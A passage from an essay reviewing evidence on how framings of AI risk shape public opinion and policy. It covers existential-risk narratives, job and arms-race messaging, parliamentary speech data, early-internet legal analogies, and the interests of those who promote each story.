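So far there are only small signs that these framings change what people attend to. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators partly because its chief executive expected AI to improve itself, but that promise barely changes the direction of the technology.

### Whether stories of doom distract from present harms

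Critics often claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* the same year that such talk also suits technology companies.

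*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant was randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone was the same across topics. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

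The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
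| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only one figure is negative, and it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent level chance alone would be expected to produce three or four apparent effects. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

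The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about attention, because a person can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose which risks to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for official agendas, research money and regulators' attention.

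Those who still think these framings distract attention are mostly concerned about institutions. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article itself argues that both sides overlook harms in poorer countries, and that rich countries' talk of existential risk draws investment into a digital economy that harms others.

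These critics can point to agendas on which existential risk is prominent, such as that of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. But to demonstrate distraction, they would have to show that present harms received less time or money than they otherwise would have. A smaller share of attention would not be enough. If a parliament held ten hearings on AI one year and 20 the next, with eight about present harms each year, the share about present harms would fall from 80 to 40 per cent even though their number had not changed.

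*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in the argument that talk of existential risk inflates investment in AI and thereby distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk attracted money, that money would not necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms.

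### Messages about jobs and the arms race

No published experiment appears to have tested the legal, economic, scientific and military variants against one another. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

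This suggests that the employment variant appeals to the public more than the original singularity does. But the test had no messages about law or automated science, and its weapons theme was not about the speed of command. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone later signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and some of his co-authors work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

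Messages about job losses may have unintended effects. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports research by Armin Granulo and colleagues, who found that expecting AI to destroy jobs can harm attitudes to democracy before any jobs disappear. Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI is not fixed and that voters can shape it. This supports Jedlička's claim that expectations have political effects of their own, although a change in attitude is far less than a social singularity.

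The best-known experiment on the arms race is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019. All its American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that the United States must stay ahead of China, while others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. Most messages changed little. The exception was Musk's warning, which GovAI says reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 per cent. Because even the comparison group had read about the race, the experiment can measure the effect of adding a warning to the race story, but not the effect of the story itself. Its respondents also knew much less about AI than people do today.

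Recent polls suggest that a question's wording can matter a lot. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The question did not include any cost of staying ahead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (April 2026) did include a cost, and most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The results are compatible, since people can value leadership but value safety more. A politician could quote either poll to claim public support.

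Framing can also change people's opinions on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied what 2,142 Americans read about AI and the environment. Reading about benefits made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of AI subsidies. The environment is not one of the singularity variants, but the result makes it plausible that a hopeful story about growth could have the same effect.

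### What legislators talk about

Legislators do not automatically pay attention to what worries the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of five countries in which 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but AI ranked low when people named the most important problems. They argue that officials and organized interests mostly decide issues that voters rank low.

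*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measures legislative attention directly, using about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model found and classified the speeches about AI and work, and it agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 per cent of 538 test cases.

Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent of the total, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about two in every thousand to about six. This growth came while warnings of extinction were prominent, which is some evidence that such warnings don't crowd out everything else. But many of the speeches treated AI as an opportunity, so they were not necessarily about harm.

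Anyone who expected the employment singularity would want to discuss how people will live without wages. Legislators hardly did.

| Response to AI at work | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating workers, for example with a basic income | 2.3% |

Speakers who described AI as a threat to workers mostly wanted regulation, and those who described it as an opportunity mostly wanted investment. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis mentioned a threat, while at least eight in ten on the mainstream right mentioned an opportunity. The radical right sounded much like the mainstream right, although earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. This suggests that parties fit AI into what they already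 believe. Chueri and Törnberg cannot show that a diagnosis changed anyone's policy, because a party that already wants investment has good reason to speak of opportunities.

Voters seem to want something different. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that every option for regulating AI scored above the middle of the scale in the seven countries it covered. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, found that some workers who fear AI will replace them also support redistribution more strongly, though people who favour redistribution may be more likely to see AI as a threat. Parliaments have not yet taken up any demand for compensation that may exist.

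### Comparisons that changed the law

Courts provide more direct evidence that how people describe a technology can affect policy, because judges publish their reasons. Matthijs Maas, who catalogued the terms for advanced AI, also surveyed 55 analogies for AI and historical cases, some from the early internet, in which the choice of analogy influenced regulation.

American libel law from that period is a clear example. In 1991, a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a library or news-stand, which cannot check everything it carries, and held that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995, a New York court compared its rival Prodigy to a newspaper because it screened its users' messages, and held that it could be liable for what they wrote as their publisher. Companies that tried to remove harmful messages were therefore worse off than those that did not, so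 Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996.

The cases differed in their facts as well as in the comparisons used, since Prodigy screened messages and CompuServe did not. A judge may also choose a comparison to justify a decision made on other grounds. Legislators who disliked the result changed the law within a year, so a comparison's legal effect can be brief.

Military AI may be a current example. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) observes that most debate about it has concentrated on autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots". The name draws attention to machines that fire and away from campaign-planning software, even though the software matters more to the battlefield singularity. This may be one reason treaty talks concentrate on weapons, and another is that weapons are easier to define than advice from software.

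### Who gains from each story

Many people who spread the variants stand to gain from them. Alarie sells legal prediction, AI companies need investors who believe in rapid progress, and defence institutions can ask for larger budgets if a rival seems about to automate its army.

Critics have examined these interests most closely in the case of the AI race. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says the industry uses competition with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying the United States should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the story that China is racing to build superintelligence comes almost entirely from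 people associated with the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some advocates of the story are sincere, but says others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the race story could work like the bank rumour. American companies and officials might speed up to beat a rival that was not racing, and China might start to race in response.

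A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it, but that interest affects how much their word counts as evidence. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a company would announce that its AI speeds up research if this is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. A reader who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should move only to 60 per cent after the announcement. If an independent laboratory had a 90 per cent chance of reporting the same result if it is true, but only a 10 per cent chance if it is false, its report should move that reader from 50 to 90 per cent.

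The same caution applies to people who reject the variants or want stricter rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. Researchers who study present harms compete with those who study extinction for some of the same grants and official attention. Their argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may still be correct, but it needs the same kind of independent evidence as a company's claim about its own model.
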